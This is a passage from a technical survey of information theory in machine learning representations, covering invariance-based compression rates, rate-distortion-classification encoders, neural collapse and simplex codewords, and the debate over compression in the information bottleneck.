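M(X) is itself an invariant task, because its value is constant within each group. No other invariant task can suffer more from the loss of information. To see why, let Y be any invariant task. For someone who knows M(X), the remaining details of X add nothing about Y, and neither do the features, which come from X alone. So H(Y|X) = H(Y|M,Z), and the excess risk is

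H(Y|Z) − H(Y|M,Z) = I(Y;M|Z) = H(M|Z) − H(M|Y,Z) ≤ H(M|Z).

If Y is M(X) itself, the subtracted term H(M|Y,Z) is zero and the two sides are equal. The worst-case excess risk is therefore H(M|Z), the Bayes risk of predicting M(X) from the features. Recognising which group an input came from has the largest excess risk of any invariant task, so the worst case can be found without listing the tasks.

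### The rate-invariance theorem

Suppose that M(X) takes at most countably many values and has finite entropy. The rate-invariance theorem then gives the lowest rate at which no invariant task loses more than d bits:

Rate(d) = H(M(X)) − d,

or zero if d exceeds H(M(X)). The lower bound follows from the data-processing inequality:

I(X;Z) ≥ I(M;Z) = H(M) − H(M|Z) ≥ H(M) − d.

Copy-or-blank features reach the bound, as they did when the input determined the label, but with M(X) replacing the label. When X is discrete, H(M(X)) = H(X) − H(X|M(X)), so the invariance saves H(X|M(X)) bits.

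The condition on M(X) rules out some simple cases, such as the distance of a continuous point from the origin, which has uncountably many possible values and would take infinitely many bits to record. Dubois and colleagues reply that computers round every number, so the tasks can also ignore differences too small to store. The rate is then finite but depends on the rounding step, and halving the step adds about one bit for a single continuous quantity.

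Dubois and colleagues also prove that the lossless rate H(M(X)) holds for nearly every commonly used loss, including the error rate. With a single noisy label, features could reach the lowest error rate with fewer bits than they need to reach the lowest log loss. This isn't possible for a set of invariant tasks, because the set always includes the noise-free task of predicting the group, and features can support that task without error only if they determine the group.

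A guarantee for unknown tasks can require a much higher rate than a guarantee for one noisy label. In the earlier example with four inputs, merging A with B and C with D lowered the rate by one bit and added only about 0.03 bits of log loss. If future tasks may depend on any difference among the four inputs, the same merger adds one bit to the worst-case log loss, because one possible task is to name the input.

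### Counting heads

Dubois and colleagues illustrate the theorem with n fair coin flips. Recording the whole sequence takes n bits. If no task of interest depends on the order of the flips, two sequences are equivalent exactly when they have the same number of heads, so that number is a maximal invariant.

In four fair coin flips, the number of heads is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, with probabilities 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. Its entropy is 2.03 bits, while the full sequence has an entropy of 4 bits. For large n, the number of heads in n flips has entropy close to ½ log₂(πen/2), so quadrupling the number of flips adds only about one bit.

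| Flips | Bits for the sequence | Bits for the number of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.03 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.37 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 11.0 |

The number of heads is enough to predict whether heads came up more often than tails, whether they came up an even number of times, and any noisy label whose probabilities depend only on the count. It is not enough to predict the first flip. With four flips, knowing the count reduces the uncertainty about the first flip only from 1 bit to 0.78 bits.

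### What a label-only code can predict

If the input determines the label, Y = f(X), and all inputs of a class are treated as equivalent, then the class is a maximal invariant and the lossless rate is H(Y), the same as the minimum for a single label. The theorem also identifies which other tasks those bits can serve.

A code that keeps only the class Y of a photograph X is lossless for every task whose label probabilities are the same throughout each class. For example, a predictor can tell animals from vehicles using the class alone. For any other label Y′, the excess risk is I(Y′;X|Y), the information that the photograph gives about Y′ beyond its class. This is positive when Y′ divides a class more finely, so the code loses information needed for those tasks.

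Suppose that one photograph in ten shows a dog and that the dogs divide equally among 64 breeds. A label-only code leaves 6 bits of uncertainty about the breed of each dog, or 0.6 bits per photograph on average. Features that determine both the class and the breed need 3.92 bits.

Nobody can recover the lost bits from the features. Dubois and colleagues warn that this is a problem if the set of tasks changes, and suggest keeping one original copy of the data and using the compressed form for duplicates. In their example, features that keep only what a caption would mention may be useless for marking which pixels belong to which object. Their choice of equivalence therefore limits how general the compressors they trained on this principle can be.

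The theorem compares the best possible predictors, but real predictors learn from a limited number of examples. Shuffling which codeword represents which group leaves the rate unchanged but can make the groups much harder to learn. *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations* (2022) adds a criterion for learning from n examples, which is the worst-case excess risk of the fitted predictors over all invariant tasks. Its ideal features permit the best prediction with unlimited data and also minimise this risk for every n.

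### Named labels and a picture to rebuild

Designers of a compression system sometimes know which labels matter but also want the picture back. For this case Wang and colleagues (2024) defined a rate-distortion-classification function. If X̂ is the reconstructed input, it is

R(D,C) = the minimum of I(X;X̂) with average distortion at most D and H(Y|X̂) at most C.

Here D limits the distortion of the image and C limits the uncertainty about the label. Without D, the problem is the information bottleneck again. Nguyen, Nguyen and Bose (2025), in *A Theory of Universal Rate-Distortion-Classification Representations for Lossy Compression*, define the problem for several labels, each with its own limit H(Y_j|X̂) ≤ C_j, but their theorems treat one label at a time.

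Limiting the loss on each of several known labels is a weaker guarantee than limiting it on all invariant tasks. Suppose an input consists of two independent fair bits, and each bit is a label whose log loss may rise by half a bit. Features that copy both bits half the time and are blank otherwise meet both limits at a rate of 1 bit. If log loss may rise by at most half a bit on every task that depends on the pair, the minimum rate under the rate-invariance theorem is 1.5 bits, because identifying both bits together is one of those tasks.

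### One encoder for many trade-offs

Training a new encoder for every combination of D and C takes a lot of computation. Nguyen and colleagues therefore study a universal encoder, which computes one set of features Z that separate decoders use to meet different targets. The encoder's rate is the lowest I(X;Z) for which every target has a suitable decoder. The rate penalty is this rate minus the R(D,C) of the most demanding target.

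The penalty can be nearly a full bit. Suppose X takes the values −11, −9, 9 and 11 with equal probability, and the label is "up" for −9 and 11 and "down" for −11 and 9. A one-bit encoder that keeps the sign of X allows a reconstruction of −10 or 10, with a squared error of 1, but carries no information about the label. A one-bit encoder that keeps the label leaves a squared error of 100. Each target alone takes one bit, but an encoder that keeps the label and also achieves a squared error of 1 needs about 1.97 bits.

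Nguyen and colleagues prove that the penalty is zero when X is a single Gaussian (bell-curve) variable, the label is another Gaussian variable correlated with it, and distortion is squared error. The label here is a continuous quantity, not a class. The proof works because, at a given rate, the Gaussian features that allow the best reconstruction also leave the least uncertainty about the label, so a single decoder could meet every target.

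The same holds for binary sources. In *Rate-Distortion-Classification Representation Theory for Bernoulli Sources*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Bose (2026) study an input that is 0 or 1 and a label that is a noisy copy of it. They compute lower and upper bounds on the rate of a universal encoder, but the formula for R(D,C) already implies that the penalty at any fixed rate is zero. If the input is fair and the label is wrong one time in ten, reconstructing the input with 25% errors takes 0.19 bits. Limiting the uncertainty about the label to 0.6 bits takes 0.68 bits, because the reconstruction can then be wrong at most 5.8% of the time. Meeting both limits also takes 0.68 bits, since a code with 5.8% errors is already within the 25% limit.

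For general sources, the 2025 theory gives a condition under which reusing an encoder designed for the lowest squared error at some rate adds little distortion. The condition is that an encoder designed for the lowest label uncertainty produces reconstructions with the same distribution as the original inputs. If it holds, the extra distortion from reusing the squared-error encoder is close to zero when that encoder's squared error is near zero or near the variance of the input, which in practice means very high or very low rates. The condition guarantees little about the label, because reconstructions can have the right overall distribution and still be paired with the wrong labels.

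Nguyen and colleagues also state that requiring the lowest label uncertainty at a given rate at most doubles the squared error. This cannot hold for every source, because with the four values above the squared error rises from 1 to 100.

### Checks on digits and house numbers

Nguyen and colleagues tested encoder reuse on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Their MNIST encoder produced three numbers with three possible levels each, which caps the rate at 3 log₂ 3 ≈ 4.75 bits. Keeping the whole digit label takes 3.32 bits, which leaves at most 1.43 bits for the shape of the digit. The cap on SVHN was 30 bits.

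They first trained encoders and decoders together, with different weights on squared error and on the log loss of a separate, pretrained classifier applied to the reconstructions. They then froze an encoder trained for low log loss and trained new decoders on its features. On both datasets, the new decoders reached distortions comparable to those of systems trained from scratch for each target.

That result seems to depend on a third term in the training loss. In *Universal Rate-Distortion-Classification Representations for Lossy Compression*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) added a penalty on the Wasserstein distance between reconstructions and originals, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. This pushes the system towards the theorem's condition that the two distributions match. In *Universal Representations for Classification-enhanced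 Lossy Compression*, Nguyen (2025) ran a similar MNIST test at 4.75 bits without the penalty and found a significant distortion gap between reused and purpose-built encoders, though the new decoders' label loss stayed close to the original system's.

The experiments test the theorem only indirectly, because it concerns an encoder designed for low distortion, while the frozen encoders had been trained for low label loss. When an encoder's training had not preserved the label, reuse worked less well and no new decoder reached a low label loss. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the decoder's limited generative capacity. The data-processing inequality gives a stronger reason, since a decoder of any size can use only the label information in the features.

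## An idealised model: class averages as codewords

When the input determines the label, the lowest-rate lossless features map each class to a single point of its own. Log loss has no rate term, so the theorems give no reason to expect ordinary training to produce such features. But Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that image classifiers approach this arrangement if training continues long after they stop making errors on the training images. They called this tendency neural collapse.

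### What the 2020 experiments measured

The terminal phase of training begins when the training error reaches zero. The log loss can still fall after that, because a network that already ranks the right class first can go on raising that class's probability. During this phase, Papyan and colleagues observed four changes in the last-layer features and the linear classifier:

- Variability collapse: the features of all training images in a class shrink towards their average, the class mean.
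- Convergence to a simplex ETF: measured from the average of all features, the class means become equally long, with the same and largest possible angle between every pair.
- Self-duality: the classifier's weight vectors line up with the class means, up to a common scale.
- Nearest-centre decisions: the classifier's answer becomes the class whose mean lies closest to the features.

Papyan and colleagues proved that variability collapse and the simplex arrangement together imply self-duality and nearest-centre decisions, provided the linear classifier is the best one for the features under squared error or has the widest margins. Nearest-centre decisions follow from expanding the squared distance from features z to a class mean μ_k, which is |z|² − 2 z·μ_k + |μ_k|². If all class means have the same length, only the middle term differs between classes, so the class with the highest score z·μ_k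 has the nearest mean.

The experiments covered three architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and seven datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, STL10, CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and ImageNet. Each dataset had the same number of training images in every class, for example 5,000 in MNIST and 600 in ImageNet. Training ran for 300 passes through the data on ImageNet and 350 on the others. Papyan and colleagues tried ten learning rates for each architecture on ImageNet and 25 on each other dataset, training 480 models in total. For each of the 21 pairs of architecture and dataset, they kept the model with the lowest test error at the end of training.

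As training went on, the spread within classes shrank relative to the spread between them, and it kept shrinking after the training error had vanished. The cosines of the angles between class means approached −1/(K − 1), the value for a simplex ETF. Collapse was not complete, though, and *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that substantial spread remained on ImageNet, even with only about half of its training images. These measurements were also made on training images, so they don't establish whether collapse occurs on new images.

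Papyan and colleagues argued that the terminal phase also improves the network. Test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 pairs of network and dataset between the first pass with zero training error and the last pass. They counted 99.9% training accuracy as zero error, or 99.6% on ImageNet, because some labels are wrong. The median gain was 0.35 percentage points and the mean was 0.50. Accuracy fell for ResNet on ImageNet (65.41% to 64.45%), DenseNet on ImageNet (65.04% to 62.38%) and DenseNet on CIFAR100 (77.19% to 76.56%). VGG gained 2.86 points on ImageNet, but the average over the three ImageNet networks still fell by about a quarter of a point.

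Three gains of nearly three points each account for most of the mean, and the other 18 pairs gained about 0.1 points on average. The selection rule also favours the last pass, since it picked the models that did best there. The comparison is between two moments of the same run, so it can't separate the effect of collapse from the other effects of longer training. The table is decent evidence that training past zero error usually does no harm on these datasets, but weak evidence that collapse itself improves accuracy.

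### The simplex

Two vectors of equal length can point in opposite directions, and three can stand 120 degrees apart in a plane. With more vectors the largest common angle gets smaller. If K unit vectors all have the same cosine ρ between each pair, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)ρ. A squared length cannot be negative, so

ρ ≥ −1/(K − 1).

A simplex ETF reaches this limit, and its vectors sum to zero. The angle between any two of them is 96.4 degrees for ten classes and 90.06 degrees for a thousand, so with many classes the vectors are almost perpendicular. A simplex ETF can be built by taking K perpendicular unit vectors, subtracting their average from each, and rescaling the results to length 1. The subtraction removes one dimension, so the vectors span K − 1 dimensions.

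### Codewords sent through noise

To explain why this figure should appear, Papyan and colleagues turned to Shannon's work on noisy channels. In their model a designer chooses K class means, none longer than 1, to serve as codewords. The label takes each of its K values with equal probability. The classifier receives

z = μ_k + Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction,

and a linear rule guesses k. The noise represents the variation that remains within a class. Since variability collapse makes this variation vanish, the designer looks for the codewords and linear rule whose error rate falls fastest as σ goes to zero. In that limit the error rate behaves like exp(−β/σ²), apart from factors that matter less and less, and β is called the error exponent.

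For the classifier to mistake one codeword for another at distance Δ, the noise must move z at least halfway towards the other codeword, a distance of Δ/2. The probability that Gaussian noise exceeds a distance t in a given direction shrinks like exp(−t²/2σ²), so the probability of this mistake shrinks like exp(−Δ²/8σ²), which gives an exponent of Δ²/8. As σ shrinks, confusions between the closest pair of codewords dominate the errors, so the code with the best exponent is the one whose closest pair is furthest apart.

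For two unit vectors with cosine ρ, the squared distance is 2 − 2ρ. In any set of K unit vectors, at least one pair has a cosine of −1/(K − 1) or more, so the closest pair has a squared distance of at most 2K/(K − 1). Dividing by 8 gives

β = K/(4(K − 1)).

Papyan and colleagues proved that the simplex ETF attains this value and that, apart from rotations and reflections of it, no other code does.

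For ten classes, the simplex has an exponent of 10/36 ≈ 0.278. Ten perpendicular codewords have a squared distance of 2 and an exponent of 0.25. The difference is modest, but the error rate depends exponentially on the exponent. *The Equality Cases of the Weak Simplex Conjecture* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the error rate of codes in which every pair of codewords has the same angle. At σ = 0.2, the error rate is about 0.08% for the simplex and 0.17% for the perpendicular codewords.

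Perpendicular codewords do worse than a simplex of the same length because they share a component, their average, which adds length without helping to tell them apart. Subtracting this average from unit-length codewords leaves a simplex of squared radius (K − 1)/K. Mulgund (2026), in *Stochastic Domination of Gaussian Maxima*, notes that perpendicular codewords therefore need K/(K − 1) times the squared length to match a simplex, which is 11% more for ten classes and 0.1% more for a thousand.

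The low-noise result was already known in communication theory. *A Proof of the Weak Simplex Conjecture* (2023) credits Dunbridge with showing, decades before neural collapse had a name, that the simplex is best in the limit of low noise. The question of whether it is best at every noise level goes back to an observation by Shannon that Rice reported in 1950. The 2023 preprint offered a proof, but Mulgund lists unresolved steps in it. In July 2026 Mulgund proved, with a computer-checked version, that among K equally likely codewords of equal length, the simplex gives the highest chance of correct decoding at every noise level. Mulgund, and independently Su and colleagues, proved that every other arrangement is strictly worse at every noise level.

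The result depends on limiting the length of every codeword. If only the average squared length is limited, the simplex is not always the best code, as Steiner's 1994 counterexample showed.

### Why the rate cannot select the simplex

The codeword model concerns channel coding, where the placement of the codewords matters. Placement does not affect the rate, which is H(Y) as long as each class has its own codeword. The table shows four arrangements of ten equally likely codewords, all of length 1.

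| Arrangement | Dimensions it spans | Distance between closest codewords | Error exponent | Rate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | 9 | 1.49 | 0.278 | 3.32 |
| Perpendicular vectors | 10 | 1.41 | 0.250 | 3.32 |
| Five opposite pairs | 5 | 1.41 | 0.250 | 3.32 |
| Regular ten-sided polygon | 2 | 0.62 | 0.048 | 3.32 |

Shrinking any of these figures to a hundredth of its size would also leave the rate at 3.32 bits, but noise with σ = 0.2 would then reduce the classifier to guessing. A low rate is therefore no reason to expect a simplex. Nor is the rate alone enough to support the claim, since made by some researchers, that the simplex is optimal for source coding.

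Only variability collapse affects the rate, and the model has to assume that the collapse is complete. Real features approach their class means without reaching them. If 50,000 training images give 50,000 slightly different feature vectors, Z identifies the image, and the rate over the training set is log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, however tight the clusters are. The rate then drops to 3.32 bits only if rounding or added noise hides the remaining differences.

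In source-coding terms, a fully collapsed encoder also compresses drastically. Buchanan and colleagues call it too lossy to preserve the information in the data distribution, though this matters only if one needs more than the label.

### Where the simplex comes from when nobody adds noise

Ordinary training does not add Gaussian noise to the features, so the codeword model shows that the end state is good but not how training reaches it. Papyan and colleagues left that question to future research. Most later theory uses the unconstrained features model, which ignores the encoder, treats the feature vector of every training image as a free variable, and minimises the training loss over features and classifier weights together. The justification is that a large network can place its training images almost anywhere in feature space. For the same reason, the model makes no predictions about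 new images.

With balanced classes, log loss alone leads to the simplex in this model. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) gives a short argument, involving neither rate nor noise, that covers the case where K codewords of length 1 serve as both features and weights. The loss on class k grows with the sum of exp(similarity) over the wrong classes. The exponential function curves upwards, so for a given average similarity this sum is smallest when all the similarities are equal. The average similarity is lowest when the codewords sum to zero. Only the simplex satisfies both conditions.

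The details depend on how the designer encodes the labels. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) studies the model with squared error as the loss. The usual target for class k is a one-hot vector, a list of K numbers with a 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere. One-hot vectors are perpendicular to each other. The classifier's offsets b_k can fit their average, and if the offsets are penalised little or not at all, the class means form a simplex. Above a threshold, raising this penalty gradually makes the class means closer to perpendicular.

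Every arrangement along this path becomes a simplex ETF once the common average is subtracted. The 2020 measurements compare angles after this subtraction, so a perpendicular arrangement also counts as a simplex. The two differ in the codeword model because its limit applies to the whole length of a codeword, including the common average. For ten classes, the exponent is 0.25 for the perpendicular arrangement and 0.278 for the simplex.

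Massion and colleagues also found that self-duality can fail. If the designer rotates all the target vectors, the best classifier weights rotate with them but the best features do not, so the weights no longer line up with the class means. For balanced classes, variability collapse still occurs for any choice of target vectors.

### Unequal classes

With balanced classes, a source code and a collapsed network both treat all labels alike, but they differ when some classes are rare. An ideal source code gives rare labels longer codewords, as in Shannon's four-letter example, but keeps them distinct. The codeword lengths depend only on the label probabilities.

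*Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (Hong and Ling, 2023) analyses the idealised model under log loss when classes differ in size. The features of each class still shrink to one point, but the angles between class means depend on class sizes. Suppose the classes come in two sizes, with n_B images in each small class and N images in all, and let λ be the geometric mean of the penalties on the weights and on the features. When λ exceeds a sharp threshold, √n_B / N, all the small classes merge into a single point, which is known as minority collapse. A class with few images contributes little to the average loss, so above the threshold, telling the small classes apart lowers the loss by less than it adds in penalty.

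Hong and Ling tested this on CIFAR10 with a ResNet18, using five classes of 500 images and five of 100. The small classes merged at the predicted threshold, √100 / 3,000 ≈ 0.0033. In another test they fixed the penalty λ at 0.005 and increased the size of the large classes while keeping the small ones at 100 images. As predicted, the small classes merged when the large ones reached 300 images each, an imbalance of only three to one. The theory was less accurate about when all ten classes would merge, which happened at a smaller penalty than predicted.

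In the test with classes of 500 and 100, the label has an entropy of 2.97 bits. An ideal source code would use about 2.58 binary digits for each common label and 4.91 for each rare one. After minority collapse the features take six values, each with probability 1/6, so the rate is 2.58 bits. Merging the rare classes therefore lowers the rate by 0.39 bits and raises the lowest possible log loss by exactly the same amount. These two changes are equal for any merger of classes that the input determines. But the merger here results from the penalties and the number of training images, not from a limit on rate. Hong and Ling prove that if both class sizes grow in proportion while Nλ stays constant and below √n_B, the class means return to a simplex ETF, with a deviation that shrinks only like 1/log N. The label probabilities do not change as the classes grow, so the ideal source code would not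 change either.

The pattern extends beyond two class sizes and log loss. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) reports that the lengths and directions of the class means depend on how many images each class has, for general class sizes and either log loss or squared error. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) finds minority collapse in contrastive learning too, which trains by pulling similar examples together and pushing others apart. It gives a method for computing the best class means but no general formula for them.

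### Softmax codes: when the simplex gives way

A simplex of K points needs K − 1 dimensions. A language model that chooses among tens of thousands of possible next words, using features of a few thousand numbers, has too few dimensions for one. Jiang, Qu and colleagues proposed the softmax code as a replacement in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (2023). A softmax code arranges K points on a sphere of radius 1 so that the smallest distance from any point to the convex hull of the others is as large as possible. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all.

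When K is at most d + 1, where d is the number of feature dimensions, the softmax code is the simplex. For ten classes, the distance is then 10/9 ≈ 1.11. In two dimensions the code is a regular polygon, and the distance for ten classes is only 0.19.

Jiang and colleagues proved, under technical conditions, that training in the idealised model leads to softmax codes when the features and weights have length 1 and the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the classifier turns them into probabilities, goes to zero. They also trained a ResNet18 with only ten feature dimensions on the 100 classes of CIFAR100. At low temperatures, the features of each class shrank towards one point and the weights approached a softmax code. Because the pairs in such a code are not all equally far apart, it matters which class gets which point. Similar classes, such as cat and dog, often ended up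 as neighbours, and forcing a different assignment made the models worse. The spacing therefore partly reflects which classes are similar, but the rate is still H(Y).

Alcala and colleagues characterised softmax codes for K between d + 2 and 2d, the cases just beyond the simplex. These codes are exactly the arrangements in which no two codewords are less than 90 degrees apart, such as the five opposite pairs in the table. There can be several such arrangements, and which has the lowest loss depends on the temperature. With six classes in four dimensions, it is a tetrahedron plus one opposite pair perpendicular to it at low temperature, and two triangles in perpendicular planes at high temperature.

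Softmax codes can also displace the simplex when the features have enough dimensions for it. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, put several linear layers between the free features and the output and trained without a penalty on the weights. With enough layers and classes (at least three layers and four classes, or two layers and six), the simplex is no longer the best solution, though training can still converge to it. Lower-dimensional figures produce larger outputs from weights of the same size because they concentrate those weights in fewer directions, and this advantage multiplies with every layer. For ten classes and four layers, a two-dimensional figure gives outputs about 20 times as large as the simplex does. As the number of layers goes to infinity, the best solution within a natural class that the paper analyses is a regular polygon.

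Width counteracts this, and Garrod and colleagues prove that very wide layers with random starting weights push early training towards the simplex. In their tests on MNIST and CIFAR10, stacking more layers on top of a ResNet-20 reduced the number of dimensions that the class outputs spanned at the end of training, while widening those layers generally increased it. With a single layer on top, the outputs spanned close to K − 1 dimensions, as in the 2020 experiments. Runs that ended in fewer dimensions generally did worse on test images. Garrod and colleagues suggest that skip connections, which most of the 2020 networks had, may help explain why Papyan and colleagues saw the simplex so consistently.

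## Measurements during ordinary training: does information about the input fall?

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that networks spend most of their training discarding details of their input, although log loss does not require it. Critics replied that the reported fall in information about the input depended on how one measures it, and researchers still disagree about what such measurements mean.

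### Fitting, then compression

In 2015 Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed describing each layer of a network by two numbers, its information about the input and its information about the label, which place the layer at a point in what they called the information plane. They suggested that training moves the layers towards the information bottleneck curve.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested this on a task small enough for direct counting. The input was a string of 12 binary digits, with all 4,096 patterns equally likely, so its entropy was 12 bits. The label followed a yes-or-no rule made very slightly random, and the input held 0.99 bits of information about it. Nearly 11 of the 12 bits were therefore irrelevant to near-perfect prediction. The networks had up to seven fully connected layers, which narrowed from 12 units to 2. Each unit used the tanh function, which maps any number to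 between −1 and 1. The networks were trained with log loss, no penalty on the weights, and stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of examples.

To estimate the information, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins, replaced each unit's output with its bin number, and counted how often each combination occurred. They did this for 50 networks with different random starting weights and training samples.

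For the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. For most of the remaining 10,000 or so passes, the estimated information about the input fell. During this compression phase, information about the label mostly kept rising in networks trained on 85% of the patterns, but it fell in networks trained on only 5%.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to the randomness of the training method. After about 350 passes through the data, the average update became small compared with the variation between batches. They argued that the weights then wandered at random, which pushed the layers to keep as little information about the input as the training error allowed. They believed that this largely explained why deep networks do not overfit. They also found that the trained layers lay close to the bottleneck curve, at different trade-offs between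 prediction and compression. Kolchinsky and colleagues later showed that accurate layers have almost no room to trade prediction for compression.

The same two phases appeared with a different, less symmetrical rule. On MNIST, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby examined only the updates and did not estimate information, so Conklin and colleagues are wrong to describe the 2017 result as one about MNIST.

### Why the true rate is infinite

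In a network without randomness, the rate equals the entropy of the features. If a single feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, each of its binary digits adds one bit. It has infinitely many digits, so its entropy is infinite, and adding more features cannot lower it.

Training cannot lower an infinite rate unless the network maps whole ranges of inputs to exactly the same features. Features that only move closer together still differ in some later digit.

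With a finite dataset the rate is finite but no more informative. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that a tanh network gives different inputs different features for almost any choice of weights. The rate for 4,096 equally likely patterns is therefore 12 bits before, during and after training, so the fall in the 2017 plots cannot have been a fall in the true rate.

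Binning makes the estimated rate finite and lets it vary, because it treats nearby features as identical. With 30 bins per unit, a layer's features fall into boxes with sides of length 1/15, and the estimated rate is the entropy of the box number. If all 4,096 patterns occupy separate boxes, the estimate is 12 bits. If training draws them together until 64 patterns share each of 64 boxes, it is 6 bits, and if they end up split evenly between two boxes, it is 1 bit. But the network computes with the exact values, so a later layer can still separate patterns that share a box. The binned estimate depends on how far apart the features are compared with the width of a bin. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the 2017 measurement with smaller and smaller bins, and the curves rose towards a constant 12 bits.

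### Activation functions and the choice of bins

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, the journal version of a 2018 conference paper), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reran the original code and reproduced the compression phase. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, a more common choice, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With 100 bins covering the whole range of activity during training, the estimated information about the input rose in every ReLU layer and never fell. A pair of larger networks on MNIST, measured with a different estimator, showed the same difference between tanh and ReLU, though each was trained only once.

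The difference can be explained with a model that has one hidden unit, which multiplies a normally distributed input with standard deviation 1 by a weight and applies tanh. With a weight of 1, the outputs spread over all 30 bins and the binned information is about 4.9 bits. With a weight of 100, almost every output is close to −1 or 1, and the estimate is about 1.15 bits. Weights usually grow during training, so a tanh unit first gains binned information and then loses it. A ReLU unit's output has no upper limit, so its binned information keeps growing with the weight.

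The choice of bins mattered as much as the activation function. When Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins evenly in a unit's input instead of its output, which makes the bins very narrow for outputs near −1 and 1, compression disappeared from most layers of the same tanh network. With bins as fine as the computer's number format, the estimated information about the input stayed at 12 bits in most layers and fell only in the smallest layers near the output, very late in training.

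Saxe and colleagues also tested whether randomness in the updates causes compression and whether compression improves prediction. Tanh networks still compressed as before when trained on all the examples at once, which removes the randomness from the updates. The shift from steady to noisy updates also occurred in ReLU networks that did not compress. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed but still overfitted, while networks of purely linear units could predict well without compressing. These experiments are strong evidence that compression does not require random updates and is neither necessary nor sufficient for good prediction.

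*Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby rejected their critics' estimation method in the public conference review, and that its own experiments again showed both phases. Better estimation cannot resolve the whole dispute, because even a perfect estimator would require a choice of noise or bins. For the linear networks, Saxe and colleagues calculated the information exactly, but only after assuming a fixed amount of noise.

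The ReLU result is also consistent with clustering. ReLU features can grow while each class becomes tighter relative to the distance between classes, and the information measured with fixed bins can then rise. Papyan and colleagues compared the spread within classes with the spread between them, so overall growth did not affect their measure of collapse.

A network can also lose information about part of its input while its total information about the input rises. In another experiment, Saxe and colleagues gave a linear network 30 inputs that affected the answer and 70 that did not. Its total information about the input rose throughout training, but its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell. This fall happened while the network was still learning from the relevant inputs, not in a separate compression phase.

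### Noise inside the network

Goldfeld and colleagues made the rate finite by adding Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit and passing the noisy values to the next layer. On MNIST, a small convolutional network made 50 errors on average without noise, 51 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, 86 with 0.2 and 2,200 with 0.5. Features at low noise levels also resembled those of the noiseless network. A network with a little noise is therefore a reasonable stand-in for an ordinary one, at least on this easy task.

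In such a network every input produces a cloud of possible features instead of a point. The rate is roughly the logarithm of the number of clouds an observer could tell apart, as in Papyan and colleagues' model of codewords sent through noise. With four equally likely inputs, three from one class and one from the other, the rate is 2 bits if all four clouds are separate. If the three clouds from the same class merge completely, the rate drops to 0.81 bits, the entropy of the label.

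Goldfeld and colleagues found that the rate fell during training in some noisy networks but not in others. In both cases, the rate changed with how tightly the features clustered, and the clusters were tighter in deeper layers. Networks without noise also formed clusters, and the binned estimate changed with the clustering. The 2017 experiments had therefore recorded a real change in the features, although the true rate had not fallen. Goldfeld and colleagues also reported new evidence that compression may not cause good prediction.

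Their estimator comes with an accuracy guarantee, but the number of samples the guarantee requires grows exponentially with the number of units in a layer. For one of their plots, guaranteeing an error of about 1.2 bits would have required 4 billion samples. They used 4 million, after checking that adding more did not change the result. The method is therefore hard to extend to layers of 512 units.

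### What each remedy measures

Every finite rate for a network with continuous features depends on some limit to precision. That limit may apply to the network's own computation or only to the measurement.

| Remedy | Whose rate it gives | What lowers the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Bins used only for measurement | A rounded copy of the features, which the network never uses | Features that move closer together relative to the bins |
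| Gaussian noise used only for measurement | A blurred copy of the features, which the network never uses | Tighter clusters, or smaller features overall |
| Gaussian noise inside the network | The features that the network uses | Tighter clusters, or smaller features overall |
| Random multipliers inside the network (continuous dropout) | The features that the network uses | Smaller differences between inputs relative to the size of the features |
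| Noise whose size the network learns | The features that the network uses | Tighter clusters, or more noise |
| Rounded (quantised) features | The features that the network uses | Inputs that share the same rounded values |

*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) stresses the difference between noise that is part of the network and noise added only for measurement. Noise added to measure one layer does not reach the next, so the data-processing inequality need not hold between layers, and a later layer can appear to carry more information about the input than an earlier one.

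The measured information also depends on how the weights are scaled. If a linear unit multiplies a normally distributed input with standard deviation 1 by 10, and the measurement adds noise with standard deviation 1, the measured information is 3.3 bits. Dividing that weight by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weight by 10 leaves the network's answers exactly the same, but the measured information falls to 0.5 bits.

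Multiplicative noise avoids this, since it grows and shrinks with the features. In continuous dropout, the network multiplies each feature by its own random number, with an average of 1. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, 2026) proved that this makes the rate finite for smooth activation functions such as tanh, provided the input has a bounded probability density and lies in a bounded region. The result extends an earlier proof for ReLU. Ordinary dropout, which switches units off at random, does not generally make the rate finite, because sometimes all the units stay on and the features keep their full precision.

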